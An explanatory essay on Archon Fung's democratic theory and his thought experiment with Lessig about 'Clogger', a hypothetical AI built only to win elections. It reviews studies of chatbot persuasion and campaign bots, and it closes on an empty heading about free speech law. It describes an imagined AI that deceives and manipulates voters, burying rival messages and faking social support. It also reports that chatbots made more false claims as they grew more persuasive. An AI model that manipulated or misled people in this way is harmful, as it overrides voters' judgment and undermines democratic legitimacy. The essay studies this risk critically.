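# Archon Fung on AI, elections and democratic participation

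## Archon Fung and his account of democracy

Archon Fung is a political scientist at Harvard University who studies how ordinary people take part in government. He holds the Winthrop Laflin McCormack chair in citizenship and self-government at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy, and joined its faculty in 1999. According to the school, he has bachelor's degrees in philosophy and physics and a doctorate in political science, all from MIT. He was the school's academic dean from 2014 to 2018. In June 2022 the school announced that he would succeed Tony Saich on July 1 as director of the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, its research centre on democracy. The Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* page still gave him that title in early December 2026. The school's disclosure of his outside activities lists a seat on the board of Common Cause, a group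 that campaigns on voting and government ethics, and consulting for Apple.

Since 2023 Fung has also written about artificial intelligence. This work draws on ideas about citizens and government that he developed over the previous two decades, mostly by studying things like police meetings and city budgets.

### Participation, deliberation and legitimacy

Participation means citizens taking part in public decisions. This includes voting, but Fung mostly studies more direct forms, such as school councils and neighbourhood meetings. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) uses "citizen" broadly to include anyone with a claim to be heard on decisions that bind or affect them. An undocumented immigrant with a child in a public school, for example, is a citizen in decisions about that school.

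Fung makes a practical case for participation, setting aside the argument that it is good in itself. Elected representatives and officials may lack knowledge, competence, resources, public purpose or the respect of the people they govern, and citizens can sometimes help supply what is missing. This view puts him at odds with Sherry Arnstein, whose much-cited 1969 essay described a "ladder" of participation that rises from manipulation at the bottom to full citizen control at the top. Fung objects that the ladder mixes a measure of how much influence people have with the judgment that more is better. He thinks that in some settings people should only advise.

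Deliberation is a form of participation in which people state positions, give one another reasons, and sometimes change their minds before anything is decided. A town meeting can fail to be deliberative even if everybody speaks and votes. If the townspeople arrive already split over a heated issue, the vote only counts the views they came with. Deliberation aims at agreement, though Fung notes that it often falls short of consensus. He also doesn't think every meeting needs deliberation. He borrows the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the wearer of a shoe knows better than the shoemaker where it pinches. For a problem like that, complaining to the shoemaker may be enough.

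Democratic legitimacy is what gives the winners of an election, or the makers of a decision, the right to govern in the people's name. Fung considers a policy legitimate "when citizens have good reasons to support or obey it". Obedience alone doesn't meet this test, because people may obey a government out of habit or fear. In Fung's example, if a government really does run for the benefit of a few big interests, many citizens have a strong reason to withhold support.

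Fung does not consider elections sufficient for democracy. Some issues come up between elections and others cut across party lines, so officials cannot tell what the public wants. In *Thinking about Empowered Participatory Governance*, Fung and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright complained that people had come to equate democracy with competitive elections, which seemed less and less able to deliver what democracy promises.

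### Police meetings in Chicago

In *Empowered Participation*, Fung (2004) looked for a stronger link between citizens and officials in Chicago, where the public schools and the police had both handed a good deal of power to neighbourhoods. The police reform, the simpler of the two, began in five of the city's 25 police districts in 1993 and went city-wide in 1995. Each of 279 small patrol areas, or beats, got its own team of officers, who had to hold open meetings with residents, usually every month.

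In *Accountable Autonomy*, an earlier article on the same reforms, Fung (2001) describes how the meetings were supposed to run. Residents and officers first list every crime and safety problem they can think of. They pick two or three as priorities, pool what they know about the causes, and agree on a plan, including who will do what. At later meetings they check whether the plan worked and try something else if it did not.

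Residents chose priorities and strategies jointly with the police. They could not hire or fire officers, though the parents and others on Chicago's school councils could hire and fire principals. Officers then had to write up the plan, its justification and its results for supervisors, who sent back incomplete plans. The city also gave a community organisation a $2.9 million contract to provide training, and its organisers estimated that they had taught about 12,000 residents in two years. Fung calls this combination "accountable autonomy", in which neighbourhoods make the decisions and central authorities train them, monitor them and step in when local discussion breaks down.

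One of the book's first examples is a neighbourhood Fung calls Lakeville, where residents and police traced drug dealing and prostitution to a sunken concrete structure deep inside a park, hidden from the street by trees. Police patrolled the spot at the hours residents had identified. The residents had the trees trimmed, found an architect, and raised more than $20,000 from the Chicago Cubs baseball team and local businesses to rebuild the park with lighting, a garden and a sports field. Illegal activity there almost disappeared. Fung argues that police acting alone would probably have offered more patrols, since that is what they know how to do.

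Few people came to these meetings. According to police records, 17 to 21 residents usually attended, along with five or six officers, in areas with 4,000 to 6,000 adults. Fung also reports a survey in which 14 percent of Chicagoans said they had attended at least one meeting in 1997. That is hard to reconcile with the police records. Total attendance was at most about 6,000 a month, or 72,000 a year. Even if nobody came twice, that is roughly 4 to 6 percent of the adults living in the beats. Either officers undercounted or many respondents said they had attended when they had not.

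In Chicago, residents of poor neighbourhoods attended meetings at higher rates than residents of wealthy ones, although political scientists usually find that richer people participate more. Fung's explanation is that poor neighbourhoods had more crime to discuss. Across 270 beats, the rate of personal crime was the only statistically significant predictor of attendance in his regression, though income and education also became significant when he dropped home ownership from the model. An extra 40 crimes per 1,000 residents was associated with about four more people at a meeting in a medium-sized beat. Within any one neighbourhood, the usual bias towards more advantaged residents remained, and homeowners and English speakers were more likely to attend than their neighbours.

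That bias did damage in a beat Fung calls Traxton. Wealthy, mostly white professionals lived west of the railway tracks that divided the beat, and lower-middle-class African Americans lived to the east. Three people had been shot dead on the east side within a year, all within a block of a house where drugs were sold. In 1996 the resident who chaired the meetings took problems in whatever order people raised them, and west-siders dominated. The police dealt with an abandoned building, street peddlers and noise from the customers of a pancake house, while the drug house mostly went unaddressed.

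In 1997 the group got a new chair, who had worked as a trainer in the city's programme. She made the group list all its problems before discussing any of them, then rank them and justify the ranking. East-side residents now raised problems they had kept quiet about. Once people had to defend their rankings aloud, the west-siders quickly agreed that the drug house belonged at the top. Residents watched the house, police made arrests, and neighbours' testimony in court helped send some of the dealers to jail. Shopkeepers on the east side reported fewer robberies. Home burglaries were harder to deal with, and the group never really solved them.

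The story supports deliberation, because the procedure changed while the beat and its inequalities stayed the same. But it covers only one beat, and Fung admits that luck played a large part, because an experienced trainer happened to live there, wanted the job and won the vote. Nobody had yet studied all the beats to see how often meetings became like Traxton's in 1996 and stayed that way.

The evidence on crime is even weaker. Between 1994 and 1998, murders in Chicago fell by 24 percent and robberies by 31 percent, but there were comparable declines in New York under a very different style of policing. Fung concludes only that Chicago's approach was not demonstrably better than the alternatives and perhaps no worse. Its advantage, for the time being, was that it gave people in poor neighbourhoods a say.

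### Three questions to ask of a public hearing

Beat meetings are one of many designs for public participation. In the 2006 article, Fung proposes comparing these designs on three scales, one each for who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and how much authority their conclusions have. He calls the space these scales form the "democracy cube".

The scale for who takes part runs from expert officials, the most exclusive group, to the whole public talking among itself. The middle of the scale covers elected politicians, paid representatives of interest groups, unpaid residents with a strong stake in the issue, people picked at random, and meetings open to all, with or without an effort to recruit those who usually stay away. Fung uses "minipublic" for all the gatherings in the middle, though other writers often use the word only for groups picked at random.

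The least demanding mode of communication is listening. The next modes are stating existing views, developing views through briefings and discussion, bargaining, deliberating, and finally applying technical expertise. At the lowest level of authority, participants only educate themselves. At successively higher levels, they sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with officials, and make the decision themselves.

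Suppose a city holds an ordinary public hearing on closing a library. Anyone may attend, but the audience is unrepresentative because those who come tend to be wealthier and better educated than the public, or to hold unusually strong views. Most of them just listen. A few speak, saying what they had already decided to say, and nobody tries to work out a common position. The hearing is advisory, because the officials have promised only to consider the testimony when they deliberate later by themselves.

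How to improve the hearing depends on what has gone wrong. If the officials have misread the public, they could invite a random sample of residents, give them balanced briefing material and let them talk in small groups. James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls work this way, and they can be useful without formal power. If poor districts always lose, better advice will not help, because officials who benefit from an unfair system typically ignore advice. Fung's example for this case is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where a newly elected left-wing party began in 1989 to move decisions about the city's capital spending from the council to open neighbourhood assemblies. Poorer residents were more likely to attend because the agenda was drains and housing. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 percent, and sewer coverage rose from 45 to 98 percent.

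If the officials mean well but do not know how to solve the problem, the city may want something closer to a Chicago beat meeting, where a small number of residents put in many hours and share real power. That design increases competence but sacrifices some breadth of participation. Fung concludes that no single arrangement can secure legitimacy, justice and effectiveness at once. He also insists that direct participation works alongside elected representatives and experts rather than replacing them.

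Fung says he built the scheme by starting from arrangements that had succeeded and tracing the features that seemed responsible. This is a reasonable way to find promising designs, but its weakness is that a city can't learn from it how often the same design fails elsewhere.

### Public debate online

Most people will never go to a hearing or a beat meeting. They encounter politics through the news, social media and conversation, which are at the most inclusive end of Fung's first scale and are the hardest to design. Fung and the political philosopher Joshua Cohen examine this kind of participation in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere* (Cohen and Fung 2021). They start from the purpose of public debate, which is to let citizens notice problems, bring them to wider attention, propose remedies and argue about whether the problems are worth addressing. To do this, citizens need somewhere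 informal to get information and talk.

They argue that a democratic public needs two kinds of things. The first is a set of individual rights and opportunities that give people equal and "substantive" communicative freedom, since a legal right to speak is of little use to someone with no real chance of being heard. The second is a set of norms and dispositions that must be widespread among the people taking part in the discussion. A state can protect the rights by law, but it is much less clear how anyone can secure the dispositions. On this account, a public with perfect freedom of speech could still debate too badly to count as democratic.

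Cohen and Fung apply these standards to both twentieth-century mass media and today's social media, and find democratic strengths and deficits in each without idealizing the earlier era. They tentatively propose remedies for governments, platforms and individual citizens to carry out. Their follow-up, *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere* (Cohen and Fung, 2023), puts more emphasis on citizens. Cohen and Fung write that digital tools have helped protest movements and open-data projects, but that the tools will fulfill their democratic potential only if users feel more responsible for how the conversation goes, which is a lot to ask of them. Regulation and good design matter too.

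### Fung's work on AI

AI takes up a small part of Fung's output. The Kennedy School credits him with five books, four edited collections and more than fifty journal articles, and the recent publications on Fung's own website are mostly about other things, among them public health, campus protests and the collapse of democracies. The Ash Center publishes a good deal on AI, but much of it is by his colleagues. His own contributions are few:

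- **2023:** an essay with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig about "Clogger", an imagined AI system whose only goal is to make its client win an election.
- **2026:** *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy: Campaigns, Elections, Movements, and Deliberation*, a preprint with Bailey Flanigan, Florian Foos and Charles Stewart.
- **July 2026:** a podcast conversation about AI and democracy, the latest of several public discussions.

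## How Clogger would work, and whether AI can change votes

The Clogger essay grew out of a US Senate hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley had brought a paper reporting that a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could predict how groups of people would answer opinion surveys if it was first fed the news those groups consume. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Hawley asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, what would happen when campaigns, companies or foreign actors used such predictions to fine-tune their approach to voters. Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern". His broader worry was that models could persuade and manipulate people one at a time, in conversation.

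Altman did not describe how that might work, so Fung and Lessig (2023) supplied a scenario in *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections*, a short opinion piece with no experiments. *Fortune* used that title when it reprinted the essay on 2 June from The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Other outlets also reprinted it. Local News Matters, a newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area, called it "Welcome to Clogocracy", and Scientific American published a version that Fung and Lessig had revised as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*.

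### A campaign in a black box

Campaigns would buy Clogger ready-made, and its only objective would be to win. It would use AI to try to change how people vote, much as Facebook and YouTube already use AI to keep people on their sites longer.

Clogger would start by writing messages for each voter individually. Since the early 2000s, campaigns have used data about voters to send them different messages, a practice called microtargeting. But a human team can only write so many advertisements. A language model could write new texts, emails and posts for every voter throughout the campaign, using the browsing and social media history that advertisers use now.

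Clogger would then improve through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system sends a message, gets a score for how well the message worked, and becomes more likely to send messages like those that scored well. Machines learned to beat people at Go and chess this way. The system learns from the scores alone, so nobody has to give it a theory of persuasion.

Clogger would also hold conversations with voters. If a voter wrote back that she didn't trust the candidate on taxes, the next message could address her objection, using whatever had worked on other people who raised it. Clogger could do this with millions of voters at once, for months.

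Because Clogger would have a single objective, Fung and Lessig argue, its messages need not be about politics. It might bury an opponent's messages under sports news, time advertisements for incontinence products to appear alongside them, or manipulate people's social media groups so that their friends seem to support its client. Its messages need not be true either, since a false message that wins a vote scores as well as a true one. Nobody would know what strategies it was using, because the system is a black box. They expect the other side to buy a rival machine, "Dogger", and argue that the resulting election would no longer be democratic.

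### What one conversation does

Researchers have since tested parts of this design on large numbers of people. Lin and colleagues published the most direct test with real candidates in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants rated the candidates before and after a text conversation with a chatbot that argued for one side. More than 2,300 Americans took part about two months before the 2024 presidential election, Waldron (2026) reports for Cornell University in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

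Few of these people changed how they planned to vote. David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a new voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The political scientist Lisa Argyle says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbot makes people feel warmer about the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Many of them had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

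A much bigger set of experiments tested persuasion on policy issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. They then measured how much people agreed with a political statement and compared this with a control group that no model had tried to persuade. The average effect across the conditions they tested was 9.4 percentage points.

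The effects fade, though not completely. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after a month. A campaign could partly make up for this by talking to people close to the election.

AI also out-persuades skilled persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

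Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters instead of beating them. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes mostly from how much material it can present, and a campaign that sends short text messages would lose much of that advantage.

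Commercial models rarely refuse this work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in an August 2025 experiment, four chatbots complied every time they were instructed to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage.

### Personal data and training

Clogger's design relies heavily on knowing the individual voter. In the 2025 experiments, this knowledge was one of the least useful things a chatbot could have. The table gives the gains Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from different changes to the system.

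| Change | Gain in persuasion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, on open models | 2.32 |
| The same method on commercial models | 0.63 |
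| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The personal information was the listener's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine facts such as age, gender and party. Clogger would have years of browsing history, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger gain from better data. Still, none of the three methods tested added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

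Microtargeting can help only if people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers have disputed this assumption, but says most scholars accept that microtargeting persuades. Perhaps people differ less in which arguments move them than campaign consultants think.

The evidence for conversation is better but mixed. In the British experiments, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. Argyle and her co-authors found no clear advantage for interaction. The British experiments were very large, which is a reason to give them more weight. But they allowed at most ten turns, and nobody has tested a conversation that adapts to a voter over a whole campaign.

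The part of these experiments closest to Clogger's learning step was a model trained to predict persuasion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, so that it could predict the movement from the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and this model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without help from a leading AI company.

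Training chatbots to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no measurable gain, so the gain came from predicting which replies would work, much as Fung and Lessig imagined. But picking replies this way is weaker than the reinforcement learning in their essay, because the chatbot itself did not change or keep learning from new voters. The researchers think their figure is probably a lower bound.

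### Truth, odd tactics and hidden strategies

Fung and Lessig wrote that Clogger would have no way of knowing what is true, but in the British experiments, 81 percent of the chatbots' checkable claims were more accurate than not. Accuracy fell, however, as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

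Rand's explanation is that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones. The experiment offers some support for this, since a model told to use made-up information made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Choosing false claims over true ones would therefore do little to help a machine like Clogger win votes. It would probably still make many false claims, because checking each one would slow it down without making it more persuasive. In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

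These experiments did not test the idea about sports news and incontinence advertisements. The researchers told every chatbot to argue its case openly, so none could look for tactics that no human campaigner would think of. Tactics based on psychological theory were not especially effective at changing opinions. "Deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening, and appeals to the listener's moral values both did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

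The claim that nobody could know Clogger's strategy seems too strong, at least when outsiders can read the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues could account for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across their conditions by counting factual claims. But they had every transcript and randomly assigned the strategies. A campaign has no obligation and little incentive to let researchers do the same.

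A chatbot that relies on facts could still manipulate people, in the sense of getting round their judgment. *DeliberationBench* (2026) looks for warning signs by comparing how opinions change after talking to an AI with how they change in deliberative polls, the method Fung suggests for officials who have misread the public. The paper treats these polls as a fairly benign kind of influence, because people mostly change their minds for reasons they endorse. It would therefore be concerning if an AI pushed opinion somewhere quite different. The paper cautions that a match would not show that the AI had changed minds in the same way.

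### The secret ballot

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which for Clogger would be a vote for its client. But Clogger could not observe individual votes. In the United States, public records show whether someone voted but not for whom. Official results show how areas voted, but only once, after the campaign is over. A program learning Go, by contrast, can play millions of games and get the result of each one.

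Clogger would have to learn from stand-ins for votes, such as survey answers, replies, donations or petition signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, show why this is a problem. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not reliably get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

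Arguing with facts was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, and a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7. The researchers could easily have missed a modest relationship, because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight, and all eight strategies worked fairly well. The results don't show that opinions and actions are unrelated.

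They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A Clogger that learned from survey answers might spend its effort softening opponents' views when it could have won more votes by getting supporters to the polls, and one that learned from petitions might make the opposite mistake. Signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is also much easier than voting.

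### Adding up small effects

The essay contains one figure for Clogger's power, in a mock disclaimer telling a voter that a message should raise the chance of a vote for "Sam Jones" by 0.0002 percent. Fung and Lessig made the number up for illustration. Read as percentage points, it means two extra votes for every million people who get the message. Sent to 150 million people, roughly the number who vote in a presidential election, the message would yield 300 votes:

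150,000,000 × 0.000002 = 300

A thousand such messages would yield 300,000 votes if the effects simply added up. That could decide a close election if the votes fell in the right states.

The effects of the thousand messages probably would not simply add up. Many of the messages would reach the same persuadable people, who can switch only once and may stop reading. The other side's messages would cancel some of the effect, and the rest would fade. Suppose a campaign spreads the messages evenly over ten months, and each loses 60 percent of its effect every month, about what happened in the first month after a conversation with GPT-4o. On election day, the remaining effect would equal that of about 110 fresh messages, or some 33,000 votes. More would remain if the fading slowed after the first month, as it may well do. Repeated contact could also build trust, and Clogger is supposed to improve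 over time, so adding up the separate effects could also underestimate the total.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an $8.9 million experiment on 2 million persuadable voters in five battleground states in 2020. Some of the voters saw anti-Trump and pro-Biden advertisements on social media for eight months. The advertisements had no detectable effect on average turnout and produced only small changes within each side. They raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure is no larger than its margin of sampling error. These results concern turnout rather than vote choice, and the advertisements were not personalised conversations.

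Clogger also couldn't detect effects this small. Even if ballots were public and it sent a message to a random half of the 150 million voters, chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 0.008 percentage points in a close race, forty times the effect of the message. Clogger could learn which broad types of message work, but not whether a single message had shifted the vote by 0.0002 points.

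### What campaigns have done

Experiments also avoid the problem of getting people's attention by paying them to take part, whereas real voters have to answer a text from a stranger. Most of the British participants kept going after two exchanges, when they could have left and still received their fee, but they had signed up to take a survey. Those in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

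In the best-known case from 2024, New Hampshire residents got automated calls before the Democratic primary in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. This crude deception had little to do with Clogger, because the calls involved no conversation and no learning from the listener.

By 2026 some campaigns were using AI to talk with voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a chatbot that supported Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the state's supreme court, in the April election. The group behind it, Defend Our Courts, used software from the company Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000, about 1 percent, replied. If one in ten of them changed their vote, as in the experiments in Canada and Poland, the conversations moved about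 1,000 votes. At the American rate of one in 25, they moved about 400, in an election Taylor won by a wide margin. Undecided voters may be easier to move than the people in those experiments, and the opening text may have had some effect on people who never replied.

More campaigns tried the same thing before the November midterms. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached roughly half its goal of more than 100 for the year, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Another firm, Vector Political, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, said 5 to 10 percent of people respond and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. So only 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients have anything like the conversations in the experiments. These figures come from companies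 selling the service, and they measure replies rather than any effect on votes.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), published four days before the election, reports that a growing number of campaigns were using these bots to record voters' concerns and sometimes to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used one. He said he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

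Campaigns control these bots more closely than they would control Clogger. They supply the approved material, and a person usually writes the first text. A candidate also has to answer for what the bot says. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a technology company that works for progressive campaigns, told NPR that the risk of a chatbot saying something false or horrific in a candidate's voice outweighs the benefits.

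Campaigns face another problem if voters distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive with people who had reason to think it was politically biased. A campaign's own bot is obviously biased, and the campaign can hide this only by concealing its connection to the bot.

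Feedback collection is the part of Clogger that has begun to appear. Tom Carroll, the co-founder of Convos, says in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* that the company gives campaigns detailed information on the most common questions and frustrations. A campaign can use that information to write its next round of messages. Carroll does not describe a system that trains itself on which replies win people over. The Wisconsin campaign's conversations, about 10,000 in all, would have given such a system far less to learn from than the 56,283 in the British experiment.

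## Why a Clogger election would not be democratic, and how to prevent one

The campaign bots of 2026 are much weaker than Clogger. Fung and Lessig's argument about democracy supposes that a stronger machine exists and considers what an election would be worth if that machine decided it. Their reasoning can be set out as five premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. If Clogger wins votes for one campaign, the opponent has to buy its rival, Dogger.
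2. When both sides have machines, the client of the more effective machine wins.
3. The winning messages come from a machine with no political ideas of its own, rather than from a candidate or party.
4. These messages manipulate voters, getting round their judgment instead of giving them reasons.
5. An election is democratic only if its result reflects what voters freely chose.

Fung and Lessig conclude that a Clogger election would not be democratic, even if the candidates gave speeches, people voted and officials counted the votes correctly. They call such a political order "Clogocracy".

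A president elected like this could carry out the party's programme, but Clogger and Dogger have no policy goals, so people may have voted for reasons that had little to do with the programme. Alternatively, the president could keep following the machine, with no agenda beyond staying in power, and adopt whatever messages and policies it predicts will secure re-election.

Clogger could win votes for politicians without improving anyone's life. If a run of well-timed messages gains more votes than a better health service, the machine will recommend the messages. Following its recommendations might still look like ordinary responsiveness, since politicians seeking re-election are supposed to do what voters like.

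Fung's idea of legitimacy requires that people have good reasons to obey their government. An election normally gives them one, which is that the people chose the government, but an election under Clogocracy would not.

### Objections

Candidates have long won elections with money and advertising, and the security expert Bruce Schneier has remarked that manipulation is older than AI. If only free choice makes an election democratic (premise 5), many past elections were not democratic either. Fung and Lessig are open to this objection because they describe Clogger as a large increase in the scale of techniques that campaigns already use. Their best reply is that Clogger would also remove human responsibility for the message. When people write an advertisement, somebody in the campaign knows what it says, and reporters can ask the candidate to defend it. Clogger might send millions of messages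 that nobody in the campaign had read. This difference is real, but it makes legitimacy a matter of degree, so it supports the weaker claim that Clogger would make elections less democratic, rather than the claim that they would stop being democratic.

Two equally good machines might also cancel out, and the election would then depend on the usual things, such as the economy and the candidates. In that case, premise 2, that the better machine picks the winner, would be false. One reply is that a small imbalance could decide a close election. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined, and would not have won the presidency without them. But bad weather could also decide an election that close, so affecting the outcome is not the same as choosing the winner. A better reply is that evenly matched machines could still ruin the debate, because voters would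 have spent months receiving messages produced without regard for truth. That would be a serious harm, but a different one from a machine choosing the president.

Voters would also still be choosing between human candidates with parties and public records, and could vote the winner out later. A candidate who pays for Clogger's messages arguably adopts them, just as a candidate adopts a speechwriter's words. This is an objection to premise 3, that the winning content comes from no candidate or party. But a candidate reads a speech before giving it, and everyone hears the same one. Clogger could promise lower taxes to one voter and more spending to her neighbour. Scientific American warned in its subtitle that an AI-driven campaign "could be all things to all people". If a majority voted for contradictory promises, no programme has majority support.

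This reply is stronger than Fung and Lessig's own point that the machines have no policy goals. A machine designed only to win votes may still send voters many messages about policy, because factual arguments changed opinions the most in the British experiments.

A commenter on *Fung and Lessig*, a post on Equality by Lot (a blog about choosing decision-makers by lottery), raised the more radical objection that voters in any mass election can only pick among options other people have set, so whoever sets the options controls policy. If that is right, ordinary elections already express the voters' will poorly, and Clogger would do less harm by undermining them.

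The experiments on factual arguments also cast doubt on the claim that Clogger would manipulate people (premise 4). Giving a voter accurate, relevant information is nearly the opposite of bypassing her judgment. But Clogger would choose its facts for their effect on her, and it could list ten true things about crime while leaving out that crime had fallen. A lawyer also selects facts, but the jury hears from the other side, whereas a voter may be talking only to Clogger. The chatbots in the experiments also became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

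One test for whether Clogger manipulated a voter or persuaded her is whether she would stand by her change of mind after learning how the machine had picked its messages. A voter won over by a fact about a tax plan probably would, while one who missed the opponent's case because Clogger kept burying it under sports news probably would not. By this test, Clogger would manipulate some voters and persuade others. Fung and Lessig's conclusion depends on Clogger manipulating enough voters to decide the result, which they assume rather than show.

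### Voluntary restraint and privacy

Candidates and consultants could agree not to use such machines. Fung and Lessig think this unlikely, because consultants might consider it their professional duty to use anything that helps their client win, and no candidate wants to give the machines up while opponents keep using them.

Events since 2023 mostly support them. Campaigns adopted conversational bots in growing numbers before the 2026 midterms, even though nobody had shown that the bots won votes. Some consultants held back because they feared that a bot would say something awful in the candidate's name, but that fear will weaken as the bots become more reliable. AI companies could also refuse the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had usage rules that restrict political campaigning, but leading models readily argued for political positions when researchers told them to. A campaign could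 also run an open model on its own computers, where no company would be checking how it was used.

Fung and Lessig expect privacy protection to help, because Clogger would need personal data to target people, tailor messages to them and track them during the campaign. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required explicit consent for using personal data to target online political ads, and it forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. American protection is patchier. For example, California's main consumer privacy law covers for-profit businesses, so it does not directly bind campaigns.

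The experiments suggest that privacy law would do less than Fung and Lessig hoped. Personal information added less than half a percentage point to a chatbot's persuasive effect, so Clogger might be almost as persuasive without it. Privacy law could still make it harder for Clogger to find persuadable voters, contact them repeatedly and get data on what they did afterwards. Restricting that data may matter most, because Clogger cannot improve without it.

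### Election regulators

Fung and Lessig also suggest that election commissions could ban or severely regulate these machines. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, is in no position to do so. In September 2024 it declined to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements, saying the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applied whatever technology people used. A month before the midterms, it had only two of the four members it needs to act, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). By early December it had been unable to act for 19 months, its longest such period in half a century, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

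The European Union's AI Act would cover Clogger, but the relevant part does not apply yet. When Fung and Lessig wrote about Clogger, the European Parliament had just added systems for influencing voters to the "high risk" list in its draft of the Act. In the version adopted in 2024, that list is Annex III, and it includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It leaves out systems whose output does not reach people directly, such as software for organising a campaign or planning canvassers' routes. Clogger would be on the list because its output reaches voters directly.

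A company could still sell Clogger in Europe as a high-risk system if it managed the risks, documented the system and made human oversight possible. The Act separately prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when they impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It isn't obvious that a changed vote would count as significant harm.

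The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the amendments as the first formal changes to the Act. The duties for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). France is due to elect a president in April 2027, before those duties apply.

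### Whether free speech law protects Clogger

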